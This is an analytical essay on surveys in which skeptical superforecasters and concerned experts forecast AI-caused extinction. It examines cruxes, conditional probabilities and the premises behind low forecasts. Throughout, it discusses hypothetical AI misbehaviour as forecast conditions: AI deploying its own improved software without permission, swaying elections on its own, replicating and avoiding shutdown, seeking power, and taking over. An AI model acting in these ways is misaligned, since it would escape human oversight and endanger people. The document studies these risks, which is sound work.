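| Two major powers declare war, lasting at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 0% | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% |
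| Superforecasters over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 5% | 2% | 1.51% |
| US government requires testing before deployment | 10% | 0.10% | 0% | 80% | 21% | 0% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0% |

The question in the first row, the METR question from the example of Blake and Yael, was the most successful convergent crux. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, it would narrow the disagreement more than any other question about events before 2030. The researchers asked it as both a ten-minute question and an hour-long one, and the 49 combines both. The next most successful question, about AI writing and deploying better AI software without permission, ranked first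 for only seven pairs.

Yet the evaluator's answer would remove only about 5% of the median pair's disagreement. Most of that would come from concerned participants lowering their forecasts, to a median of 22.8%, if 2030 arrived without a positive finding. The skeptics' median would rise tenfold after such a finding, but they gave the finding only a 1% chance. The drill between A and D works in the same way.

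The question would resolve much more of the disagreement between some pairs. Riley, a concerned participant whose forecast was 30%, gave the finding a 55% chance, while Flint, a skeptic whose forecast was 1.1%, gave it 1%. On the researchers' measure, the question would resolve 23% of their disagreement. For other pairs, it would leave the disagreement unchanged or even widen it, because participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Several concerned participants thought it might be reassuring, since it would mean evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. James, a skeptic, pointed out that the abilities might be very weak and that the finding would probably lead people to work harder on safeguards.

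This question also doesn't seem to identify a premise that the low forecast depends on. For someone whose three forecasts matched the skeptics' medians, the relative risk would be 10, but 90% of the risk would come from futures in which evaluators had found no such abilities by 2030.

The second-best convergent crux by median VOD was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI performance in some major field would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone agreed this would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that AI had learned to improve itself. Again, the disagreement was expected to narrow largely because concerned participants would become less worried if it didn't happen.

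### Questions that divide people or tell them nothing

The strongest divergent crux was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their forecasts of AI catastrophe. For the median pair, the question would increase disagreement by about 10%. Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic whose forecast was 0.0000001%, wouldn't change it either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and the gap between their forecasts grows.

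Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question would ignore the researchers' change of mind. One, Gus, said that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that the reasons for the change would matter more than the change itself.

Six questions, including some that come up constantly in arguments about AI, had no value for the median member of either group. One such question was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. The median concerned participant thought this 80% likely, and the median skeptic thought it 10% likely, but settling the disagreement wouldn't change the median forecast of catastrophe in either group.

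Economic growth of 4% a year was no better as a crux. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and some noted that the United States had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

The threshold in the growth question may have been too low. The researchers also asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. This was the concerned group's most informative question, with a POM VOI of 8.93%. The concerned participants' median probability was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it as proof that very powerful AI existed, and others as proof that people had managed to control it. So two people could come to agree that AI will cause explosive growth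 and then change their forecasts of catastrophe in opposite directions.

Poor wording probably spoiled a question on at least one useful topic. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals will all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, an idea known as instrumental convergence. But a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate this had no value for the median member of either group. Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it, and Ume, a concerned participant, thought it wouldn't be hard to demonstrate. The evaluator question is about much the same topic and did far better.

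The groups disagreed about the next few years as well as the distant future. Their forecasts of what would happen by 2030 often differed sharply, as the figures for testing show. They also disagreed about what those events would mean. Even once they knew the evaluator's answer, their median forecasts would be far apart, at 1% and 25% after a positive finding and 0.10% and 22.8% without one.

Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. For skeptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or higher. For concerned participants, it was whether alignment researchers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mainly treated a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared.

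The superforecaster question comes closer to meeting the definition of a load-bearing premise than the evaluator question does. For someone with the skeptics' three median forecasts, the relative risk would be 10, and half of the risk would come from cases where the event happens. But this explains very little about why that person's forecast is low, because the event could happen for almost any reason.

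### Finding common ground without forecasts

In 2025, two groups of writers tried a less formal approach by publishing a joint statement of what they agreed on. One group had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. The other had written "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did.

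They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone builds "strong" artificial general intelligence, and that if this happened soon, AI would not be normal at all. Their main crux therefore appears to be whether, and how soon, such systems will exist. This has the form of a good convergent crux, because both sides have similar expectations once they suppose these systems have been built.

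The skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study would not have chosen this crux. Most of them already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, yet they put the chance of catastrophe at around 0.1%. The writers were also discussing how much AI will transform the world, which is a broader subject than extinction. Two people could agree that strong AI would be far from normal and still give probabilities that it would kill everyone that differ by a factor of 100.

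## Which premise carries the skeptics' low forecasts?

As a group, the skeptics don't seem to rely on any single premise. Their forecasts rule out some of the obvious candidates, and each of the others explains only part of the gap between their 0.12% forecast and the concerned group's 20%. A few individual skeptics may depend heavily on one belief.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, most of the written disagreement was about whether AI will become capable enough by 2100, whether it will have goals that lead it to kill everyone, whether killing everyone will remain hard, and whether society will respond adequately. We can test each premise as we did forecaster A's shutdown belief, by asking how far the forecast would rise if the premise were false.

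Rosenberg and colleagues published the forecasts but not most of the ratios, sums and ceilings that follow. Many of these calculations combine group medians, so they describe a hypothetical skeptic who holds the median view on every question.

### Late arrival

The median skeptic's low forecast of catastrophe by 2100 doesn't depend on powerful AI arriving late. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group's 88%. Since a conditional forecast can't exceed P(U) / P(C), a skeptic with both median forecasts can put the risk given powerful AI at no more than 0.12% / 90%, or about 0.13%, which is barely above the unconditional forecast of 0.12%.

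The skeptics distinguish powerful AI from AI that surpasses people at everything. They expect a long tail of important tasks to keep needing humans, as has happened with self-driving cars, and they expect AI to take longer to acquire physical skills than mental ones. When the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

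The skeptics expect a long gap between powerful AI and displacement, which the Forecasting Research Institute lists as a question for further research. A reader of the Institute's summary objected that the displacement question is hard to interpret, because people might choose to defer to AI advisers that serve them well, or might gradually become AIs themselves.

Late displacement could explain more of the low forecast than late powerful AI does. Someone who answers 2450 thinks displacement becomes more likely than not by that year, but could still give it a 5% chance before 2100. Even if every catastrophe required displacement, that person's forecast of catastrophe given displacement could then be at most 2.4%. For it to reach the concerned group's 20%, the skeptic would have to give displacement by 2100 only a 0.6% chance. That is a very confident view for someone who is 90% sure that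 AI will outperform people at nearly all mental work by then.

Concerned participants argued that the gap would be short because AI that matches human researchers would speed up its own development. Kim, a skeptic, replied that the leading AI companies employ a few hundred of the world's millions of brilliant people, and could hire many more if they thought it worth the cost. Xander, a concerned participant, answered that finding and training people takes years, while a company could run copies of an AI researcher cheaply. Dean, another skeptic, pointed out that the copies would need chips and data centers, which also take years to build.

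Some skeptics also stressed that AI would need physical bodies. Flint argued that extinction would first require AIs with "major physical penetration in our lives". But Flint gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI-controlled robot would be able to assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, and would forecast a 1.10% chance of catastrophe whether or not that happened. Building a model car is much easier than running a factory, so this doesn't refute the argument. Still, questions about AI's ability to write long programs, solve famous mathematical problems and beat superforecasters at forecasting also had no informational value for the median skeptic.

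### The difficulty of killing everyone

Many skeptics said extinction is unlikely because some people would survive almost anything. Ike thought a nuclear war with today's weapons would probably kill 60% of humanity but not 99.99%. He noted that about three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live in rural areas at a subsistence level. Claire cited Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that outsiders can reach only by air or sea.

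The concerned participants replied that these obstacles exist in today's world, which an advanced AI could change. Pascal imagined AI winning enough public favor to reshape the economy over several years, until few people lived in inaccessible places and the AI knew where to find those who did. Riley expected that a very advanced civilization could cause extinction with only the equivalent of a small laboratory.

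The study allows a fairly direct test because the researchers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The table compares the answers with forecasts of existential catastrophe and of a wider set of bad outcomes.

| Outcome | Skeptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
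| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of six bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the six in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Asking about the deaths of 60% of humanity instead of nearly everyone cuts the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about 170 to about 30, which closes roughly a third of the gap on a log scale. If the median skeptic became convinced that any AI disaster killing 60% of people would go on to kill the rest, their forecast would rise about eightfold, from 0.12% to 1%. That rise is larger than B's when one condition comes true, but much smaller than A's 500-fold rise.

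The skeptics relied on this premise to very different degrees. Dean gave a 1.5% chance of nearly everyone dying and a 2.1% chance of 60% of people dying, so the possibility of survivors in remote places hardly affected Dean's forecast. Hank thought 60% dying was four or five times as likely as full extinction. On a call, Blake gave 1.5% for 60% dying and 0.1% for extinction, a factor of 15.

The premise also depends on what the AI wants. Pascal asked whether people would change their forecasts if an AI could exterminate humanity using less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes, and Claire, who had compared humans to ants that people mostly leave alone, thought it might matter. Kim saw a tension in the concerned view, because a very powerful AI has little need to exterminate people, while a weaker one has more need but is more likely to fail. This tension doesn't arise if an AI kills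 people as a side effect of some other project, because it wouldn't need a reason to want them dead.

### Lesser disasters and longer periods

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also surveyed both groups about a range of long-term outcomes. They measured well-being by how people in the median country rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

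| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| People use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
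| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI itself | 2.5% | 1% |
| Well-being between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| Powerful AI isn't developed | 10% | 12% |

The first six rows make up the wider set of bad outcomes. The groups' forecasts for that set before 2100 differ by a factor of only 4.6, which Rosenberg and colleagues take as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks when the question covers more kinds of harm. The disagreement does shrink, but the two groups are largely worried about different harms.

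The skeptics' six medians add up to about 7.6%, the same as their forecast for the whole set. Low well-being accounts for 6.5 points of that, and extinction for only 0.06. The concerned group's six medians add up to 23.5%, well short of their 35% forecast for the set, but extinction accounts for 15.5 points of the sum. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from including futures with low well-being that the skeptics consider more likely than the concerned group does. The skeptics think the most likely of these is one in which people use AI to do great harm, for example by creating a surveillance state, which could happen without anyone losing control of AI.

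Over a thousand years, the groups' forecasts are closer still, at 30% and 40%. The concerned group put most of its risk before 2100, with 3% in the following century and 1% in the eight centuries after that. The skeptics gave 12% and 20% for those later periods. They seem to expect the same dangers, but later.

The numbers only partly support that reading. The skeptics' 7.6% risk over the 77 years then left before 2100 is equivalent to about 10% per century. Their risk is only slightly higher in the following century, at 12%, and then falls to about 2.4% per century. They didn't think the bad outcomes would mostly be delayed until after 2100. The thousand-year question also covered all six outcomes together, so it can't show whether the groups would agree about extinction even in the long run.

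Time clearly mattered more to some skeptics. James said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Blake compared forecasting extinction before 2100 to trying to hit a tiny bullseye in geologic time. Blake also reported giving extinction by 2200 a 4% chance on another forecasting platform, but didn't make clear whether that included causes other than AI.

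### Goals that lead to extinction

The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would cause extinction on purpose. Their median forecasts for that outcome differ by a factor of about 800, compared with about 18 for people using AI to cause extinction. Both outcomes require powerful AI and a way to overcome the difficulty of killing everyone. The much larger gap on the first therefore suggests that the groups disagree especially strongly about AI's goals, or about whether people could stop an AI that had dangerous ones. However, the gap on misuse might be smaller partly because concerned participants expect AI to cause a catastrophe before anyone misuses it that badly, and so give misuse a low probability.

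Skeptics thought an AI could have dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to expect it. Gus argued that an AI might be indifferent to people and just as happy doing pure mathematics. Blake pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Dean and Ash added that deception and violence take resources and carry risks, so an intelligent system would often have easier ways to achieve its goals.

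Concerned participants replied that an AI indifferent to humans could still harm them. People build on animals' habitats without hating the animals, and an AI pursuing almost any large project could likewise use land, energy and materials that people need. Xander asked why an AI that could easily kill most people would leave them in control of the Earth's resources just when it needed those resources most.

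Eve offered a more technical objection from an essay by Andrei Plakhov of the Russian technology company Yandex. The classic story of an AI that turns the world into paper clips assumes a goal with no upper limit. Plakhov argues that in practice engineers would ask for many paper clips within a certain time and budget, and the reward would level off. Such a machine might steal, evade taxes or injure workers, but it would gain nothing by conquering the world.

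Wesley answered that most researchers who worry about AI don't rely on the paper clip story. They fear that an AI will understand its instructions but not care, rather than misunderstand them. Wesley also cited a mathematical result suggesting that many kinds of agents tend to seek power, including ones that settle for "good enough". Stella added that somebody will eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that AIs with limited goals may be unable to stop it. Eve doubted that the mathematical result applied to systems trained as Plakhov describes, and Dean thought that general AI would have more complicated goals than the result assumed.

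Gus forecast a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and thought there was a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction. If Gus became certain that every such AI would seek extinction, the forecast could rise by a factor of 6.7 at most, to about 3.3%. Gus's other reasons would still have to account for the remaining 96.7% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Answers to the questions about events before 2030 also suggest that skeptics care more about what AI does on its own than about how capable it is. Nine of the ten skeptics who answered would become more worried if an AI, without being asked, wrote better AI software and deployed it without permission. The same was true if an AI influenced an election on its own initiative. Nine of eleven would become more worried if evaluators found that AI could replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The belief that AI will stay under control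 is the closest the skeptics come to a shared premise. But the median skeptic would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 0.2% after an AI deployed its own software and 1% after the evaluators' finding.

### Deployment and society's response

The median skeptic thought there was a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, for example because it cost too much or because governments agreed to hold it back. The concerned group's median was 4%. This is one of the survey's clearer disagreements, but it can't explain much of the skeptics' low forecast. Subtracting both the 20.4% and the skeptics' 10% chance that nobody develops powerful AI leaves about a 70% chance that it is developed and deployed. Even if development and deployment were certain, the median skeptic's forecast could rise only from 0.12% to about 0.17%.

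Society's response is harder to rule out. James compared humanity to an immune system that reacts whenever AI does something harmful, so that early harm leads to stronger defenses. James's forecast was also low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, since worried researchers work hard on safeguards. James described this as a "warning paradox" and acknowledged that it might be unwise to have more faith in the researchers' progress than they had themselves.

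Riley, from the concerned group, was unimpressed by humanity's record because the world had come close to nuclear war several times and had responded poorly to climate change, and because regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. Riley also thought each company would accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe if it saw a larger chance of great wealth.

The skeptics' low forecasts don't seem to depend much on early regulation. The researchers asked whether the US government would adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030. The median skeptic gave this about a 50% chance and would forecast a 0.14% chance of catastrophe if it didn't happen, compared with 0.10% if it did. The difference should be larger if the skeptics were counting on early regulation to prevent catastrophe. They could still be relying on action after 2030, or on precautions by companies.

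The skeptics' red flag of two escalating AI disasters is a harder test of the premise, because the second would suggest that people hadn't learned enough from the first. Even then, the median skeptic would put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1.3%.

### Many steps that must all go wrong

The 1.3% is the highest figure in the study's main table of the skeptics' conditional medians. Elsewhere, Rosenberg and colleagues give 1.5% for an AI changing the result of an election on its own, but the table lists 1% for that event. Either way, none of the events before 2030 would bring the median skeptic close to the concerned group's 20%.

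This is some evidence that the skeptics' low forecasts don't depend on a single premise, but it isn't conclusive, because a 2030 event may provide only weak evidence about a premise that concerns the rest of the century. The shutdown drill had the same limitation, since even a bad result would raise A's forecast only to 6.7%.

The skeptics explain their low forecasts by saying that many things would all have to go wrong in a short time. In the final survey, three skeptics called this their main disagreement with the concerned group. Teshi, a member of the concerned group, described the skeptics as multiplying the chances of several steps that lead to extinction, while people like Teshi multiply the chances of several steps that lead to survival. Multiplying the steps to extinction tends to produce a low estimate of risk, and multiplying the steps to survival tends to produce a high one.

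As with forecasters B and D, moderate disagreements about each of many steps can produce the whole gap between the groups. Suppose catastrophe requires the skeptics to be wrong about all four of the main points in the written debate. A skeptic who gave each step a 19% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would arrive at about 0.12%. A concerned participant who gave each step 67% would arrive at 20%. Their final forecasts would differ by a factor of about 170, even though their estimates for each step differed by a factor of only about 3.6. These illustrative figures show why disproving any single objection might leave the skeptics' forecasts low.

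This may be what confused Wesley in a call with Blake. Blake thought that AI might become powerful enough to cause extinction, that current safeguards seemed inadequate, and that researchers might not invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how anyone who believed all that could give extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance. Blake had said elsewhere that they doubted about equally that AI would have the means to cause extinction and that it would intend to, so Wesley was probably looking for one decisive objection that Blake didn't have.

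The moderator suggested another explanation, that Blake saw the world as so complex that countless unforeseen developments could prevent a catastrophe. Blake thought this might be fair. Wesley asked why complexity should help, since unforeseen developments could just as easily make things worse.

Blake answered partly that complexity adds time. Several of the skeptics' objections may therefore depend on the same premise, that change will be slow. James made the connection explicit, saying that it would take a long time to develop the AI, then more time for it to become misaligned, then a long time for it to kill everyone. Slow change would also give society longer to respond. If change turned out to be fast, every step could become more likely at once, and a forecaster who seemed to have four separate objections would have been relying largely on one.

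The survey results fit this idea quite well. The concerned group gave higher probabilities than the skeptics to both extinction and a wonderful future, with well-being above 8. The skeptics gave higher probabilities to futures with middling well-being and to futures in which people don't deploy powerful AI widely. They seem to expect AI to change the world less by 2100, for better or worse.

However, the skeptics' forecasts changed little in response to the questions that tested rapid change most directly. If the computing power needed for the best performance in some major field of AI fell a hundredfold within a month, the median skeptic's forecast would rise only to 0.3%. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, it would rise to 0.5%, and four of the eleven skeptics wouldn't change their forecasts at all. The growth question is a flawed test because it excludes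 production by AI that humans don't control, so such growth would also mean that people had kept control of a very productive AI. An expectation of slow change may plausibly underlie the skeptics' other premises, but these forecasts don't show that it accounts for most of their doubt about catastrophe.

### Where one premise may matter

Rosenberg and colleagues also identified each participant's best crux, the question they would learn most from. This can help to find people whose forecasts depend on one belief. The median POM VOI of the best cruxes was 9.5% for the skeptics and 5.3% for the concerned group. The skeptics' mean was much higher, at 16.5%.

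The gap between the skeptics' median and mean implies that some skeptics had very informative questions. Six of the eleven scored 9.5% or less, so the other five must have averaged at least 25%, about the same score as the superforecaster in the tree study whose forecast would rise a hundredfold.

These scores probably exaggerate how much people depend on one premise. Choosing each person's highest score from up to 37 questions favors answers that are high by chance, and ten minutes is little time to think about a conditional forecast. The same calculation for the concerned group gives an average of at least 18% for its top five, so strong dependence on one question isn't limited to people with low forecasts. A high score also doesn't always identify a premise about AI. For some skeptics, the highest-scoring question may have been whether other superforecasters would change their minds.

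Kim's answers are easier to interpret. Kim forecast 0.02%, but would raise that to 5%, a relative risk of 250, if evaluators found by 2030 that AI could replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Kim reasoned that a single mistake or malicious person might then release an AI virus that nobody could detect or hunt down. But Kim gave the finding only a 0.1% chance, so cases where it occurs account for just a quarter of Kim's risk, and its POM VOI is about 12%. By these figures, the finding would be a red flag for Kim but not a premise on which Kim's low forecast depends.

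Kim's forecast may depend on this premise more than the question with a 2030 deadline shows. Kim would presumably also be alarmed if evaluators first made the same discovery in 2040. Most of the risk Kim forecasts might therefore depend on whether AI gains these abilities at any time before 2100, while the 2030 question captures only the part that could show up early. The same problem affects every skeptic who expects the important events to come late in the century.

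Gus's forecast would also rise to 5% after the evaluators' finding, but from 0.5%, and Gus gave the finding a 3.5% chance. About a third of the risk in Gus's forecast therefore comes from cases where the evaluators make this finding, and its POM VOI for Gus is about 9%. The factor by which Kim's forecast would rise is 25 times as large as Gus's.

The Forecasting Research Institute warns users of its public data that the same person's forecast of U can differ from one crux to the next. People who revised their forecasts gave reasons that involve a variety of premises. One skeptic raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1% after deciding that AI might not care about humans at all and that the transition to AI control might be dangerous. Another went from 0.1% to 0.12%, partly because AI tools might prove too useful to restrict. A third went from 0.05% to 0.07%, explaining that 77 years is a very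 long time.

One skeptic's 0.2% forecast was mostly an allowance for being wrong rather than a result of any of these premises. They had answered a series of questions from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who breaks the risk from AI into a chain of conditions, and their answers implied a probability of roughly 0.002%, about a hundredth of their forecast. They explained that they had been rounding up because the events were so far away and because they disliked forecasting zero, and they cut the forecast to 0.1%, which was still almost entirely an allowance for being wrong. If an opponent persuaded them that one condition was five times as likely as they had thought, the implied probability would rise to 0.01%, but the forecast would rise only to about 0.11%.

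## Can the conditional probabilities be trusted?

The conditional probabilities can be trusted only as rough guides. Every score and ratio so far comes from numbers people typed into a survey, often after ten minutes' thought or less. Those numbers can help identify a premise worth asking about, but their errors are often as large as the differences between questions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people can make conditional forecasts accurately at all.

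### Answers that contradict each other

McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often gave impossible answers at first, with P(C) × P(U|C) larger than P(U). This is the conjunction fallacy, the same mistake as in the Linda problem. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% might picture a world where AI has already killed thousands of people and decide that 2% sounds about right, without checking it against the 0.1%.

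One expert in the tree interviews gave impossible figures for three events. In the surveys, an automatic prompt asked respondents to revise impossible answers, and the researchers followed up on any that remained.

Only six of the 647 sets of answers in Rosenberg and colleagues' study were still impossible after this kind of correction, but consistency is a weak test. Someone who picked all three probabilities at random would pass three quarters of the time. The test is also much stricter for skeptics. Suppose C has a 20% chance. A skeptic who gives U a 0.1% chance fails with any P(U|C) above 0.5%. A concerned participant who gives U a 25% chance passes with any P(U|C) from 0% to 100%.

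When a forecast fails this check, the forecaster's correction can be informative. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% gives C a 20% chance and would move to 2% if it happened. C alone would then contribute 0.4%, which exceeds the total of 0.1%. The skeptic can fix this by raising P(U) to at least 0.4%, cutting P(C) to 5%, or cutting P(U|C) to 0.5%. The first correction would mean that the low forecast had been wrong, while the other two would leave it unchanged. A survey that prompts people to revise should therefore record which number they changed and why.

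### A forecast that nobody gave

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the forecast for the case where C doesn't happen from each participant's other three answers. This saves time, but any error in P(C) spreads to the calculated forecast and then to the score. Their hypothetical skeptic forecasts 1% and would move to 3.37% if C happened. The table shows the results for different values of P(C) with those two answers held fixed.

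| P(C) | Calculated forecast if C doesn't happen | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 0.41% | 9.5% |
| 25% | 0.21% | 14% |
| 29% | 0.03% | 20% |
| 30% | Below zero | Impossible |

Raising P(C) from 20% to 29% doubles the score, and raising it to 30% makes the answers contradictory. The superforecasters' average P(C) in the tree study rose by about this much, from 19% to 28.4%, when they forecast the questions about 2050 and 2070 a second time.

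The score of the skeptics' top question in the other study, on whether superforecasters would become much more worried about AI, may be inflated in this way. If that doesn't happen by 2030, the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe is 0.02%, a figure that was calculated and that no skeptic stated. For most other questions, the equivalent figure is about 0.1%. For someone at 0.1% to drop to 0.02%, about four fifths of the risk would have to come from scenarios in which superforecasters do become much more worried, which the median skeptic gave only a 5% chance. That is possible, but it seems an odd thing to believe about other people's opinions. The researchers also discarded four sets of answers to this question, more than for any other.

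One remedy is to ask for both conditional forecasts and check whether they average to P(U). FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for an AI forecasting tool, describes software that forecasts both cases together because separate runs could give inconsistent forecasts. This guarantees that the two forecasts are consistent, but both could still be wrong. A survey of human forecasters could show them the calculated figure and ask whether they believe it.

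### Why listing scenarios can raise a forecast

The superforecasters' average forecast of extinction was 0.25% in July 2023. Between February and May 2024, seven of the eight judged the sixteen combinations of four events, and their judgments combined to give a forecast of 0.94%. A psychological theory predicts a rise like this even if nothing happened in between.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

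s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the strength of the evidence a person finds for each description. Splitting A into parts can increase its total support but not reduce it. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the figures added up to 73%. Splitting up unnatural causes raised their total too, from 32% to 53%. Since about nine in ten deaths are natural, the first split brought the students closer to the truth and the second took them further away.

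A related bias is partition dependence. People tend to start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little. With two possibilities they start at 50% each, and with sixteen they start at 6.25% each.

This could matter a lot for a tree, because fifteen of its sixteen scenarios include at least one alarming event. Suppose a forecaster thinks the four events are unrelated and gives each a 10% chance. The chance that none happens should then be 66%, and the chance that all four happen should be 0.01%. If the forecaster's answers end up halfway between those figures and an equal share for each scenario (6.25%), the chance of no event falls to 36% and the chance of all four rises to 3.1%. With a 10% chance of extinction after all four, that scenario alone would contribute 0.31%, three times the whole forecast of someone who started at 0.1%.

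Splitting probably can't explain the entire rise in the study. One superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five didn't change their forecasts. Together, these increases raise the average of the seven forecasts by 0.5 percentage points. At least another 0.15 points seem to come from averaging the scenarios' probabilities separately from the forecasts within each scenario.

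The 0.5 points could be due to splitting or to several months of AI news. McCaslin and colleagues mention both explanations and can't separate them. The five people whose forecasts didn't change are some evidence against a strong effect of either kind. But the form showed each person their earlier forecasts and the total implied by their new answers, so they could have adjusted those answers until the total matched their earlier one. A better test would randomly assign half of a larger group to judge scenarios and the other half to give a single forecast on the same day.

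### Why multiplying steps can lower it

Splitting a forecast into conditions can also lower it. The skeptic who worked through Joe Carlsmith's chain of conditions got about 0.002%, a hundredth of the 0.2% they had forecast directly. Every condition in the chain has to hold, so the probabilities multiply, whereas the branches of the tree are different ways the future could go, so their risks add up.

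Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. This is hard because by the fifth step the forecaster has to imagine a world that has already gone wrong four times. Forecaster B gives each of five conditions a 28.6% chance and reaches 0.13%. But if harmful AI systems have already fooled their developers, that is evidence that institutions are weak, which makes a late government response more likely. If B's five probabilities should be 28.6%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the forecast would be 1.6%, more than twelve times as high.

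A list of steps can also leave out routes to catastrophe that skip one of them. For instance, an AI system might cause a catastrophe without hiding anything if people depended on it too much to switch it off.

One quick check is to ask B for the steps to survival as well. If B also thinks survival requires three things to go right, and gives each a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of survival is 73%. That leaves 27% for catastrophe, so B can't accept both calculations. Comparing them won't show which is right, but it would show how much the 0.13% depends on how B set out the problem.

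### What "if C happens" means

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". They acknowledge that people could read this as asking about the effect of the event, with everything else held equal, or about what the event would indicate about the world. In their example, new AI regulations might reduce the risk, but a government's decision to pass them might mean that AI had become alarming.

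The two readings can give opposite answers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI looks alarming by 2030. Congress has an 80% chance of passing strict rules if AI looks alarming and a 20% chance if it looks harmless. Without the rules, the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the alarming case and 1% in the harmless one. The rules halve both risks.

| | Risk with rules | Risk without rules |
|---|---|---|
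| Congress decides, and the forecaster learns the result | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| A coin toss decides | 1.85% | 3.7% |

Someone who hears that Congress has passed the rules should become more worried, even though the rules halve the risk. Two people who agree on every number in this example could therefore appear to disagree, with one answering 3.3% on the survey and the other 1.85%.

Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants gave the first kind of answer. Xander, for example, took a year of 15% economic growth as a sign that people had built extremely powerful AI and survived it for at least that year. This reading is right for finding out what news would change a forecast but wrong for choosing policies. The researchers say they can't draw many conclusions about whether participants thought the events themselves would be good or bad. A survey could avoid the confusion by asking both questions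 and specifying in the second that a lottery decides whether C happens.

The same issue comes up in a debate about conditional prediction markets, where traders bet on U and get their money back if C doesn't happen, so the price estimates P(U|C). The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to choose government policies. Critics object that the prices reflect what a decision would reveal as well as what it would cause. In the example, the market would show a 3.3% risk with the rules and 1.9% without them, and a government that took the difference to be the effect of the rules would reject rules that halve the risk.

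Defenders can reply that a decision reveals nothing new if the government follows the market price and has no information that traders lack. Another solution is to make a few of the decisions by lottery and pay out only on those. Neither helps with most questions about AI risk, since nobody has promised to follow the prices and many of the events aren't decisions. Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, put the chance of extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't. If the difference were read as the effect of a shutdown, it would be an argument for leaving such systems running. The conditional pairs that McCaslin and colleagues posted on Metaculus need the same caution.

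People may also picture different versions of the same event. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, an AI resists being shut down. A worried forecaster may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic imagines something harmless that technically meets the criteria. They would appear to disagree about what the event implies, though they might react identically to any actual case. Ash, a skeptic, thought evaluators' criteria for dangerous abilities could be met "in an underwhelming way", and Kim said much would depend on whether the result was "real". Giving everyone the same detailed, invented news report might help.

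### Asking the same people again

The superforecasters in the tree study rated most of the questions twice, first in the one-minute survey and again about two months later in the longer one. The table shows the correlation between their two sets of answers, where 1 means a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relationship.

| | Questions about 2030 | Questions about 2050 and 2070 |
|---|---|---|
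| P(C) | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Forecast if C happens | 0.2 | 0.92 |
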